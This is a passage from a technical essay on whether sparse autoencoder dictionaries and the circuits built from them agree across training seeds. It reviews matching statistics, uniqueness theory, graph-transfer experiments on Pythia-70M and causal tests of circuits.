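| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, TopK, 16,384 latents | PW-MCC | 0.82 |
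| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, ReLU, 16,384 latents | PW-MCC | 0.47 |

The spread depends less on the matching rule than on the threshold. Many-to-one matching can only make partners easier to find, but when Paulo and Belrose tried it, their share of matched latents hardly changed. No single threshold suits every model. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, because that was roughly where adding a latent stopped helping the smaller dictionary. An average such as PW-MCC can't be converted into a share of matched latents, since 0.82 could mean that every latent has a fairly good match or that most have an excellent one and some have none.

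The two GPT-2 Small rows are the most informative comparison, because the threshold and the matching rule are almost the same. One difference is that Lim and colleagues required a match in both of two other runs. But if 94% of latents match in any one run, at least 88% must match in both, so this requirement can't explain the whole drop to 57%. The rest presumably comes from differences between the SAEs. Leask and colleagues trained theirs with a sparsity penalty, while Lim and colleagues used TopK, on a different layer and different text.

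That fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that ReLU SAEs are more stable, but Song and colleagues found the reverse, and it is too early to say which design is the most stable. Part of the disagreement comes from the set-up. Song and colleagues chose the setting with the highest PW-MCC for each design, so their figures show each design's best result, not its typical one. Their ReLU SAEs also had many latents that were rarely or never active. These latents match almost nothing, and they lower the score because PW-MCC averages over all latents. The ranking of designs also changes with the model. JumpReLU scored 0.49 on Pythia-160M, close to ReLU, but 0.74 on Gemma-2-2B, close to TopK.

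Sparsity has a clearer effect on stability. In Lim and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-70m, 64% of latents were stable at *k* = 64, 56% at *k* = 128 and only 3% at *k* = 256. At *k* = 256, 69% of the latents were never active, but only about 16% of the active ones were stable. A looser threshold, calibrated to chance similarity, raised the share of matches at *k* = 256 to only 13–15%. Because a larger *k* normally gives a better reconstruction, choosing a dictionary by its reconstruction error can favour a less stable one.

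Training length matters about as much. At *k* = 64, Lim and colleagues set aside the latents that matched in only one of the two other runs. Of the rest, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion.

All of these figures may somewhat overstate how much the runs agree. Lim and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, used the same text in the same order for every run, which Lim and colleagues think makes the runs easier to match. It is unknown how much the runs would agree if the data were reshuffled between them.

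### Directions that can rotate

Some disagreement could persist however well the SAEs are trained. Suppose a concept fills a plane and has no natural axes, so that its activations form a circle:

$$x(\theta)=(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta)$$

Coefficients can't be negative, so an SAE might cover the plane with four latents at right angles, pointing east, north, west and south. Any point on the circle needs at most two of them, with coefficients $|\cos\theta|$ and $|\sin\theta|$. The average L1 cost is

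$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi}\bigl(|\cos\theta|+|\sin\theta|\bigr)\,d\theta=\frac{4}{\pi}\approx 1.27$$

Rotating all four latents by an angle $\varphi$ changes the coefficients to $|\cos(\theta-\varphi)|$ and $|\sin(\theta-\varphi)|$. The reconstruction is still exact, and the average sum of the coefficients is still 4/π because the average is over the whole circle. The training loss is therefore the same at every angle, so the angle training arrives at depends on the seed.

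If each latent in one run's dictionary is 30 degrees from its closest match in another run's, the cosine similarity of each pair is about 0.87. The two dictionaries then share all their latents if a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7, and none if it requires at least 0.9.

A threshold of 0.7 never detects this kind of rotation in a plane, because the best cosine is lowest at 45 degrees, where it is still 0.71. In three dimensions, a latent that points equally along all three of the old axes has a best cosine of only 0.58. With $d$ axes, the lowest possible value is $1/\sqrt{d}$. Rotation alone could therefore explain a best match of 0.10, like that of the Supreme Court latent, only in a space of at least a hundred dimensions, which seems like a lot for one concept.

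Real models contain curved concepts. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B's activations for days of the week, colours, temperatures and years lie on smooth, low-dimensional shapes, which they call manifolds. Moving an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples towards "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly. The SAEs they trained usually tiled such a shape with many overlapping latents, each covering a limited region, rather than representing it with a small fixed group. For years, for example, some latents responded to the final digit, so they activated every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

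Bhalla and colleagues suggest that dictionaries change with the seed because many different tilings can represent the same shape equally well. But their main experiments compare types of SAE and levels of sparsity, not seeds.

The idea also doesn't easily explain why larger dictionaries agree less. With eight evenly spaced latents on the circle instead of four, the average penalty falls to about 1.05, which favours the finer tiling. But two such tilings can be rotated at most 22.5 degrees from each other, so each latent in one has a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92. On a single circle, then, more latents should make matches easier to find.

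Lim and colleagues found related evidence while trying to predict stability from a single run. Their best single predictor was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. More crowded latents tended to be more stable, although the team had expected crowding to leave latents free to rotate and so make them less stable. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one was more crowded about 82% of the time and more frequently active 61% of the time.

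When Lim and colleagues compared activity on new text, matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 at *k* = 64, while the second-best match had a correlation of almost zero. This suggests that the matches are genuine, at least in terms of what the latents respond to, and don't arise merely because crowded latents have some nearby direction in the other run. Interventions would be needed to establish whether matched latents play the same part in the model's computation.

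This counts against the idea that crowded patches of latents cause most of the instability, but it doesn't rule out rotation in general. Four latents at right angles to one another have no close neighbours, so if rotation affects such groups, the unstable latents would be the isolated ones, which is what Lim and colleagues found.

### Training that stops too early

Some of the disagreement may exist only because training stopped too early. Paulo and Belrose attribute it to the SAE loss being nonconvex, which lets training settle in different local minima. But agreement rose with training in their experiments and in those of Lim and colleagues. Song and colleagues saw the same for all seven SAE designs they tested, and agreement was still rising for at least one when training stopped.

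There are signs that premise 1 does not just reflect limited compute, and that more training would not lead every run to the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose trained on eight times as many tokens as Lim and colleagues and still found only 42% of latents shared on Pythia-160M, though their dictionary was larger and their criterion stricter. At *k* = 256, stability stayed near zero throughout Lim and colleagues' training runs. In one of Song and colleagues' tests on synthetic data, the ReLU SAEs' recovery of the true directions peaked at 0.72 and then fell to 0.63 as training continued.

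Those synthetic tests also suggest that dictionaries disagree more when their size doesn't match the number of true directions. Song and colleagues generated data from a known set of directions and trained TopK SAEs with either too many latents or too few. With 160 latents for 80 true directions, the best matches to the true directions averaged 0.95, but the match between two runs averaged only 0.77. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the first averages over the 80 best matches and the second over all 160 latents. The surplus latents were near-duplicates that differed between runs. With 80 latents for 800 directions, the figures dropped to 0.75 and 0.60.

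The first result matters for the argument against circuits because it shows that two dictionaries can disagree even when each contains a close match for every true direction. Low agreement therefore doesn't show that either dictionary has missed the network's features. But researchers still can't tell which latents are surplus.

Dictionaries for language models are probably too small overall, since a language has an enormous number of rare concepts. Song and colleagues made some synthetic directions much more common than others and found that the common ones got more than their share of the SAEs' latents. Similarly, on Pythia-160M, the least frequently active group of latents had an average cosine of 0.51 with their matches, compared with 0.96 for the most frequently active group. But frequency can't fully explain stability, since Lim and colleagues found that it predicted stability poorly.

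### When is a sparse dictionary unique?

Mathematicians have known for some time that sparsity can make a dictionary unique even when it has more directions than the space has dimensions. The main requirement is the spark condition. Call a list of coefficients *k*-sparse if at most *k* of them are nonzero. A dictionary $A$ satisfies the condition at level *k* if two different *k*-sparse lists never produce the same activation:

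$$Af=Af' \ \Rightarrow\ f=f'$$

This holds exactly when any 2*k* of the dictionary's directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, so 2*k* can't exceed the number of dimensions. Lim and colleagues used Pythia-70m activations, which have 512 dimensions, so their *k* = 256 is the largest value for which the condition can hold.

Dictionary B from the coloured-shapes example fails at *k* = 2, because two different pairs of its latents add up to the same activation.

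The uniqueness theorem that Song and colleagues use, adapted from Hillar and Sommer, says that the data can be rich enough to settle the dictionary. Suppose two dictionaries $A$ and $A'$ satisfy the spark condition and both reproduce a suitable set of activations exactly, using *k*-sparse coefficients. Then

$$A'=APD$$

where $P$ reorders the columns and $D$ rescales them. These are the harmless differences, so any two runs that meet the conditions have found the same dictionary.

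Song and colleagues apply this to TopK SAEs, which limit the number of active latents to *k* by design. The reconstruction must be exact, or nearly so, and decoding any *k*-sparse list of coefficients and then encoding the result must return the same list. This round trip guarantees the spark condition because if two different *k*-sparse lists produced the same activation, the encoder would have to return both from one input, which it can't do.

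The theory held up well on synthetic data with the right number of latents and the right *k*. TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs. PW-MCC rose and fell with this recovery during training, which supports using it when the true directions are unknown.

The 2025 preprint of *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) claimed that TopK training directly optimises for the theorem's requirements. The 2026 version calls these requirements sufficient conditions, acknowledges that nobody can verify whether real activations meet the condition on the data, and treats high PW-MCC on language models as evidence of approximate consistency without a guarantee.

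The caution is justified. The theorem's set of activations has size

$$k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

for a dictionary of $n$ latents. For the Pythia-160M dictionary with 16,384 latents and *k* = 20, that comes to about 10¹³³, and Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. Far fewer activations might be enough in practice, but they would still have to contain the features in varied combinations, and language doesn't supply every combination. A labrador never appears without a dog. The two axes of a circular concept are almost always active together, which is why nothing in the data fixes their angle.

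The other conditions are doubtful too. SAEs leave some reconstruction error, as the error terms in attribution graphs show. The number of features present surely varies from token to token, while TopK allows the same number, *k*, for every token. Because the directions overlap, the encoder can pick up interference and select the wrong latents, in which case the round trip fails.

Even if every condition held, the theorem would compare only dictionaries with the same *k*. In the coloured-shapes example, dictionary A satisfies the spark condition at *k* = 2 and dictionary B at *k* = 1. With suitable data, each could be the unique answer at its own *k*, and the researcher would still have to choose between them.

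## Do circuits change when the dictionary changes?

Premise 2 can be false even if two dictionaries share few latents, because a circuit's edges depend on the network as well as the dictionary. The network stays the same when the dictionary's seed changes, so the two circuits might contain the same information arranged differently. Testing this requires separating what the network contributes to each circuit from what the dictionary contributes.

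### Three matrices

The simplest attribution graph connects an SAE at one layer to an SAE at the next. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, writes it as a product of three matrices:

$$W = E\,J\,D$$

The matrices, read from right to left, trace an influence through the network. $D$, the decoder of the earlier SAE, turns a change in one latent's coefficient into a change in the activation. $J$, the network's Jacobian, gives the change in each number of the next layer's activation per unit change in each number of this layer's activation. Li computes $J$ at a single token and holds the other tokens constant. $E$, the encoder of the later SAE, turns the change in the next layer's activation into changes in the later latents' scores, which are the numbers the encoder computes before it selects the active latents. The entry $W_{ji}$ is therefore the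 change in the score of later latent $j$ per unit increase in the coefficient of earlier latent $i$.

Only $J$ belongs to the network. A new seed replaces both $E$ and $D$.

Most of the graph is redundant. Activations in Pythia-70M have 512 numbers, so $J$ has about 262,000 entries. With 16,384 latents at each layer, $W$ has about 268 million, all computed from $J$ and two fixed dictionaries. The graph therefore has about a thousand times as many entries as $J$ but contains no more information about what the network does at that token.

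Transcoder graphs have the same form, but less of their content comes from the network. For two latents at the same token, the product $z_i(d_i \cdot e_j)$ is the coefficient times an entry of $W$, with $J$ equal to the identity. For influences between tokens, Ameisen and colleagues also put a Jacobian between the decoder and the encoder. Their Jacobian leaves out the MLPs, which the transcoders replace, while Li's includes the MLP. Changing a transcoder's seed therefore replaces part of the computation as well as the units that describe it, so agreement between SAE graphs would not guarantee agreement between transcoder graphs.

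### Computing one graph from another

Suppose two seeds give dictionaries 1 and 2, and every decoder direction in dictionary 1 is a weighted sum of decoder directions in dictionary 2. Collect the weights in a matrix $M$, so that $D_1 = D_2M$. Suppose the encoder rows of dictionary 1 are likewise weighted sums of those in dictionary 2, so that $E_1 = NE_2$. Then

$$W_1 = E_1JD_1 = (NE_2)\,J\,(D_2M) = N(E_2JD_2)M = NW_2M$$

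By Li's transfer theorem, anyone who has the second graph and the two sets of weights can compute the first graph exactly, at every token. The dictionaries can differ in size, and their latents need not match one-to-one.

The coloured shapes are a case where this works. Here $J$ is the identity and the readouts are the same for both dictionaries, so only $M$ matters. The first matrix below is the two-edge graph of the separate attributes, and the second is $M$, which builds each whole object from two of them:

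$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\end{pmatrix}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The result has the four edges of the whole-object graph. The theorem doesn't apply in the other direction, because any weighted sum of whole objects contains as much colour as shape, and red alone contains no shape.

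Even after an exact transfer, the two researchers still have conflicting explanations. The theorem guarantees that both graphs predict the same response in the next layer to small changes, but it doesn't establish which set of units the network uses.

The theorem would also be nearly trivial if $M$ and $N$ were unrestricted. A dictionary with 16,384 directions in a 512-dimensional space almost certainly contains 512 that are linearly independent, and weighted sums of these can produce any direction if negative weights are allowed. Every graph would then transfer to every other, including one built from random directions. The result is only interesting if the weighted sums are short, so Li allowed at most 32 latents in each sum and no negative weights.

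Short sums will rarely be exact. If $\Delta D = D_1 - D_2M$ and $\Delta E = E_1 - NE_2$ are the errors in fitting the decoder and the encoder, the error in the graph is

$$W_1 - NW_2M = \Delta E\,J\,D_1 + NE_2\,J\,\Delta D$$

How large this is for real dictionaries is an empirical question.

### The test on Pythia-70M

Li trained TopK SAEs on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M in eight runs, each on about 200 million activations. Every SAE had 16,384 latents, with 32 active per token. Six runs started from different random weights, and two started from the same weights but saw the data in a different order.

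These runs provide the direct evidence of equal quality that Paulo and Belrose's comparison lacked. Every run left between 10.90% and 10.94% of the variance unexplained at layer 3, and between 15.5% and 15.6% at layer 4. Yet only about 20% of the layer-3 latents had a counterpart in another seed's dictionary with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Reordering the data reduced this overlap nearly as much as changing the starting weights did. In the two runs that shared their starting weights, only 30% of latents had such a counterpart, and the share had been falling during training.

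To build $M$, Li took each decoder direction from one run and searched the other run for directions whose weighted sum approximated it. The search added one latent at a time until the sum reached a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the original direction or used 32 latents. Li fitted the encoder rows the same way. The fitting used only the directions, except that Li chose the limit of 32 by checking graph scores on separate text. The graph is therefore a reasonable test of whether the weighted sums capture anything real.

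The score is the share of the first graph's squared edge weights that the transferred graph reproduces:

$$s = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert W_{1,t} - \widehat{W}_{1,t}\rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert W_{1,t}\rVert^2}$$

Here $t$ runs over 1,024 tokens from outside the SAEs' training data. A perfect transfer scores 1, and an empty graph scores 0. Strong edges count for much more than weak ones because the weights are squared.

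| | Different starting weights | Same starting weights, different data order |
|---|---|---|
| Whole graph, one-to-one matching | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Whole graph, weighted sums | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Active latents of run 1, using all latents of run 2 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Active latents of run 1, using only the active latents of run 2 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

On the whole graph, weighted sums reproduced 0.57, compared with 0.22 for one-to-one matching. So a researcher who compared two graphs by pairing up their latents would greatly underestimate how much the graphs have in common.

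Some of the gain comes from flexibility, since a sum of 32 latents can fit more than a single latent can. To measure this, Li randomly rotated the second run's dictionary, which destroys any correspondence between the runs, and refitted the sums. The score was 0.13. Sums of the same number of randomly chosen latents, with refitted weights, never scored above 0.003. Flexibility therefore explains only a small part of the 0.57.

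The sums were not especially short, though. On the text Li used to choose the limit, the score was 0.25 with one latent per sum, 0.40 with four and 0.52 with sixteen, and it was still rising at 32. Among decoder directions, 20% needed only one latent from the other run, while 29% never reached the required similarity. Among encoder rows, 76% never reached it. So for most latents at the later layer, the theorem's condition doesn't hold even approximately, and the scores are evidence about imperfect transfers.

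Researchers also don't look at the whole graph, which includes thousands of latents that are inactive at the token in question. Ameisen and colleagues found that latents that are never active together can still have large weights between them, and these weights don't affect the network's behaviour. Li therefore also scored the part of the graph that connects latents active in the first run. The transfer reproduced 0.85 of that part when it could draw on every latent in the second run, but only 0.47 when it was limited to the latents active in that run.

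This last figure comes closest to comparing two graphs as researchers would draw them, and it supports premise 2. Less than half of one graph, by squared weight, could be recovered from the nodes and edges of the other, even with weighted sums. With one-to-one matching, the score was 0.36. But the 0.85 shows that much of the apparently missing part is in the second dictionary, in latents that the second graph omits.

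### What happens at the cutoff

TopK sets a latent's coefficient to zero if its score falls below the $k$th highest. Suppose $k = 2$ and four latents have scores of 3.00, 1.01, 1.00 and 0.20. The first two are active. If a slight change in the activation raises the third score to 1.02, the third latent's coefficient jumps from 0 to 1.02 and the second's drops from 1.01 to 0. The third latent then replaces the second as a node in the graph, although its score rose by only 0.02.

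If an active latent in the first run is a sum of five latents in the second, the theorem requires the edges of all five. The second run's graph includes only the latents with the 32 highest scores, so some of the five may be missing because they scored just below the cutoff.

Li tested this explanation by restoring latents to the second graph, starting with those closest to the cutoff. Restoring the nearest tenth of the inactive latents recovered 73% of the loss, which would bring the score from 0.47 to about 0.75. Restoring a random tenth recovered 11%. The lost edges are therefore concentrated near the cutoff. But the nearest tenth is more than 1,600 latents at each layer, about fifty times the number of active ones, so adding only a few latents near the cutoff could not repair a graph small enough to read.

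Even latents that match closely are not always active together. When an active latent had a counterpart in the other run (decoder cosine of at least 0.9), that counterpart was active on the same token 84% of the time. In the other 16% of cases, the first graph has a node that the second lacks, even though both dictionaries contain the latent.

The set of active latents is just as sensitive within a single run. When Li removed one active latent at layer 3, the set of active latents at layer 4 changed 92% of the time. On five pairs of published TopK SAEs for small Pythia models, the figure was between 74% and 89%. On Li's own SAEs, when a removal changed which latents were active, the latents that switched on or off accounted for 79% of the squared change in coefficients on average.

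A standard attribution graph doesn't capture this because it holds the set of active latents fixed. Li removed one latent and measured the graph's error in predicting the later coefficients, on a scale where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 matches predicting no change. The median error was 0.84. When Li applied the graph's predicted changes to every latent's score, including inactive ones, and then ranked the scores again, the median error fell to 0.05. The derivatives in $W$ were mostly accurate, and the error came mainly from holding the active set fixed.

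Repeating the ranking step improved predictions of the coefficients but worsened predictions of the network's output, so these results don't show that graphs should always repeat it. Li tested this on sentences in which the model had to choose a verb, such as "is" or "are", to agree with a noun. After each intervention on a latent, Li put the predicted coefficients back into the model and compared the resulting shift towards the correct verb with the true shift. The average error was 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.285 with the ranking repeated, which is worse than the 0.237 from assuming that nothing changes. Even the exact coefficients gave an error of 0.269.

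This is because the SAE's coefficients jump when latents swap places at the cutoff, but the network's activation does not. The SAE's reconstruction error changes to offset the jump. Li's patches included the jump but not the offsetting change in error. So the swaps are largely a by-product of the SAE's selection rule, at least on this task and this pair of SAEs. If the same is true of differences between seeds, many of the nodes that appear in only one graph reflect where each SAE's cutoff happened to fall.

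A different activation function might reduce the problem. In two published ReLU SAEs for a version of Pythia-70M, removing a latent moved at least one later latent across zero in 69% of cases, but the latents that crossed accounted for only 5% of the squared change in coefficients. A ReLU coefficient passes through small values on its way to zero. JumpReLU, which Ameisen and colleagues use in their cross-layer transcoders, does jump at each latent's threshold, but one latent crossing its threshold doesn't push another out of the active set. Li's comparison between seeds used only TopK, so it can't show whether ReLU or JumpReLU would make graphs more alike.

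### How far the result extends

The test covers one small model and one pair of neighbouring layers. Its SAEs were trained on far fewer activations than the published ones, and longer training makes dictionaries agree more, so the 0.47 might be higher for fully trained SAEs. Li also doesn't compare circuits for particular behaviours. The tokens come from ordinary text, and Li didn't prune the graphs, label the nodes or write down an explanation. Two graphs could share 47% of their squared weight and still lead a reader to the same account of how the model picks a verb, or share 90% and differ on an edge that account depends on.

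The graph is first-order, meaning it uses derivatives taken before any intervention, which describe small changes well and large ones less well. On Li's SAEs, even with the ranking repeated, the error rose from 0.05 for removing one latent to 0.46 for removing sixteen at once. A transferred graph has the same errors, so even if it matched another seed's graph perfectly, both would still be wrong about large interventions.

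Real circuits also pass through many layers, and the dictionary's influence could build up across them. Li tried to predict the effect of an intervention two layers later by translating it into latents at the middle layer and then back into an activation. The median error was 0.88, compared with 0.05 when Li skipped the middle dictionary and used the network's own activations. Using the exact coefficients at the middle layer didn't help, because the information that mattered was in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The experiment was run only once, but it suggests that comparisons between neighbouring layers may understate how strongly circuits spanning more layers depend on their dictionaries.

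### Changing the type or size of dictionary

Ameisen and colleagues compared circuits for the same prompt, varying the type of transcoder instead of the seed. For the Copenhagen prompt, where the cross-layer version collapsed a chain of seven latents, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with single-layer ones, though both versions had 10 million latents in total. This is a difference in how the parts connect, so it satisfies premise 2 more clearly than a changed node does.

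On another prompt, however, Ameisen and colleagues measured how much of the influence on the output they could trace back to the input tokens without running into an error term. They could trace a fraction of 0.61 in the cross-layer graph and 0.37 in the single-layer one. A more lenient score, which gives credit for explaining part of a path, was almost the same for both, at 0.80 and 0.78. Neither score settles whether to prefer the cross-layer graph because it accounts for more, or the single-layer graph because it may be closer to the network's actual sequence of steps.

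Enlarging the dictionary seems to cause no more recombination of latents than changing the seed does, at least among the latents that transferred at all. Li expressed the latents of a dictionary with 2,048 latents as sums of latents from the dictionaries with 16,384. Among the decoder directions that the sums could reproduce, 86% needed two or more latents, compared with 88% between two seeds of the larger dictionary. For circuits, Ameisen and colleagues report that larger dictionaries leave less of the graph to error terms, with diminishing returns.

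Some evidence also counts against premise 2. Ameisen and colleagues traced addition in both their 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with its own transcoders, and found the same parallel paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum. They note that this largely agrees with earlier research on individual neurons, which used no learned dictionary. They also suspect that some of the less important latents in their addition graphs are artefacts. The parallel paths are therefore better supported than the full list of nodes. But the two models are different networks, so comparing them isn't a controlled test of changing the dictionary.

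Planning is a similar case. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied how Qwen-3 models complete "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", a model must anticipate "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter model, they found latents for "accountant" that feed latents for saying "an". They built each model's circuits with its own dictionaries, taken from one published set of transcoders for models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They found latents for the planned word even in models that usually chose the wrong article.

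Their definition of a planning latent makes the claim easier to check with another dictionary. A latent counts if it is active on the last word of the prompt and either promotes the planned word or has that word in at least five of the ten texts that activate it most. Latents from another dictionary could meet this test even if their directions were different. If a second set of transcoders split "accountant" into three latents, all three could qualify and the explanation would stay the same. If the second set had only a general latent for finance, the explanation would need revising.

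Grouping latents before comparing graphs follows the same idea. Researchers usually group them by hand, as with the three "Digital" latents in the acronym graph. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) proposes an automatic method. It describes each latent by the contexts in which it is most active, weighted by how strongly, and groups latents with similar contexts. The paper proves that small changes in two latents' contexts change the measured distance between them only slightly, and it gives retraining an SAE as one reason contexts might change.

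The theorem doesn't limit how much retraining can change the contexts in which each latent activates. If training with a second seed divides the same contexts among more latents, grouping those latents could make the circuits look alike. Grouping can't do this for a latent with no close counterpart, such as the one for Supreme Court citations.

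## Do causal tests show that a circuit belongs to the network?

Researchers who rely on causal tests need each circuit to predict what the network does when someone interferes with it. They don't need circuits to agree with one another, so they can accept that Li could recover less than half of one seed's graph from another's. Suppose a circuit contains a latent for plural subjects, with an edge to plural verbs. A researcher can subtract that latent's contribution from the activation, run the rest of the network and check whether "are" becomes less likely. The result depends on how the network responds, even though the researcher used the dictionary to choose the experiment.

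On this view, it doesn't matter that a different seed would have led to different experiments, just as it doesn't matter where a scientist got a hypothesis that later survives testing. This contradicts premise 4, that no other evidence favours one dictionary over the rest.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, designed tests that apply in the same way to any dictionary, whichever latents it contains. The task, called indirect object identification (IOI), was for GPT-2 Small to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". To test sufficiency, they replaced activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much higher the model still scored "Mary" than "John". To test necessity, they kept only the average activation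 plus whatever the dictionary had failed to reconstruct. If the model could still answer, the reconstructions had left out something the task relies on. To test control, they edited one fact in the activation, such as which name was the indirect object, and checked how the model's answer changed.

For comparison, they built a dictionary using their knowledge of the task. Its direction for "Mary" as indirect object was the average activation on prompts with Mary in that role, minus the average over all prompts. Some SAEs trained on IOI sentences allowed edits about as effective as those made with this dictionary. So latents learned without labels can give researchers control over a network. But because the tests don't measure which latents a dictionary contains, two very different dictionaries can both do well on them.

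### Measuring how much a circuit explains

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, extended causal testing from dictionaries to whole circuits. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, and studied how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects. They used pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". For each latent, they estimated how much the model's preference between "is" and "are" would change if that latent took its value from the other input. Running the model separately for every latent would have been too slow, so they used gradients to estimate the effects and kept the latents with the largest effects.

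They then tested the resulting circuit by ablation. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(M)-m(\emptyset)}$$

$m$ is the average preference for one verb form over the other, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit and $\emptyset$ is the empty circuit, in which every unit has its average value. A circuit scores 1 if it performs as well as the model and 0 if it does no better than the empty circuit. Faithfulness in this formula means agreement with the network's output and does not require the circuit to follow the same internal steps.

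Completeness is the same score computed for everything *outside* the circuit, and ideally it is 0. If the rest of the network can still do the task, the circuit is missing part of the mechanism. A circuit can be enough to do the task and still score badly on completeness, because the network may have a second way of doing it outside the circuit.

In circuits built from latents, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. Ablating just a few nodes from the latent circuits eliminated the model's performance, while the same effect took hundreds of neurons. These results were encouraging for dictionaries in 2024, but the comparison with neurons is flawed because the latent circuits also included error nodes. Each error node holds everything that an SAE failed to reconstruct at one place, and Marks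 and colleagues acknowledged that counting it as equal to a neuron is unfair. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the model.

The figure for neurons also depends on how researchers search for circuits. *RelP* (2025) estimated effects with a different method and found more faithful neuron circuits on the same kind of task. The supposed advantage of latents is now in dispute, as the title of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) indicates.

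The circuit that Marks and colleagues interpreted in detail was much less faithful than the circuits behind their headline figures. To keep the labelling manageable, they raised the threshold for including a node, which left 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. If the full model favoured the right verb by 4 units of log-probability and the empty circuit by 0, the 86 nodes would favour it by 0.84. Their diagram shows a plausible algorithm in which some latents detect the subject's number and others carry it past an intervening clause to the verb, but by this measure the circuit accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour.

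Causal tests better support a narrower claim, that a particular group of latents carries a particular influence. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then inspected the latents in the classifier's circuit and ablated those they judged irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its accuracy at predicting gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to guessing. Another dictionary might have divided the gender information differently, but this result would still hold.

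### Training a dictionary on its effects

If causal effects are the right test, one could also train the dictionary to pass it. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the usual reconstruction loss with one based on the network's output. They inserted the SAE's reconstruction into the network, ran the remaining layers and minimised

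$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}}=\text{KL}(\hat y,\,y)+\phi\sum_i |z_i|$$

The KL divergence measures how far the modified network's predictions $\hat y$ are from the original predictions $y$, and $\phi$ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. The network's own weights stay fixed during training. The loss therefore doesn't reward an end-to-end dictionary for using latents to represent patterns in the activations that never affect the output.

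Braun and colleagues worried that the reconstruction might reach the right output by an unusual route through the later layers. They therefore also trained a version with an additional penalty for changing the activations in those layers. On layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, they compared three dictionaries that damaged the model's predictions by similar amounts:

| Training method | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in prediction loss |
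|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Preserve the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Preserve the output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end dictionary needed less than half as many active latents as the standard one. The final predictions were about as good, but the activations in later layers were much further from the original ones. Its latents also differed greatly between seeds, while those of the other two dictionaries were similar from one seed to the next. So Braun and colleagues found a wider range of solutions when they trained only for the right output. Penalising changes in later layers restored most of the agreement between seeds, but the dictionary then needed a few more active latents.

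A small example shows how an intervention can produce the right output by a route the network doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation has two directions, $u$ and $v$. The value along $u$ is +1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, but no later layer reads it. Later layers would respond to $v$, but its value is always 0 on real text. The network actually gets the subject's number from somewhere else. A researcher now hypothesises that $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ is the number direction, and copies the activation's component along it from a singular sentence into a plural one. The change is

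$$\sqrt2\cdot\frac{u+v}{\sqrt2}=u+v$$

This moves $u$ from −1 to 0 and $v$ from 0 to 1, which activates a dormant pathway. Later layers respond to $v$, and the model shifts towards a singular verb, as the hypothesis predicted.

A standard SAE's reconstruction loss penalizes such a latent, because the latent would add $v$ to reconstructions of activations that contain none of it. Training only on the output removes that penalty. Causal tests and reconstruction accuracy therefore detect different errors, and a dictionary that passes both checks is more trustworthy than one that passes only one.

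### Matching outputs by another mechanism

In Olah's absolute-value model, a transcoder gained a latent for one repeated data point, $p=(1,1,1,0,\ldots)$. The extra latent adds

$$p\cdot\text{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b)$$

to the output, where $\lambda$ and $b$ are learned numbers. To see what a causal test would reveal, take $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$. When $x=p$, the dot product $p\cdot x$ is 3, so the latent has a coefficient of 1 and writes $p$, which is the right answer. The ordinary latents for the first three positions have shifted so that they stay inactive at this point.

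We first ablate the latent by subtracting its contribution from the real network's output. The first three outputs fall from 1 to 0, exactly as the circuit predicts. The test succeeds even though the network never computed anything specific to $p$, because subtracting a vector from the output has the same effect whatever process produced that vector.

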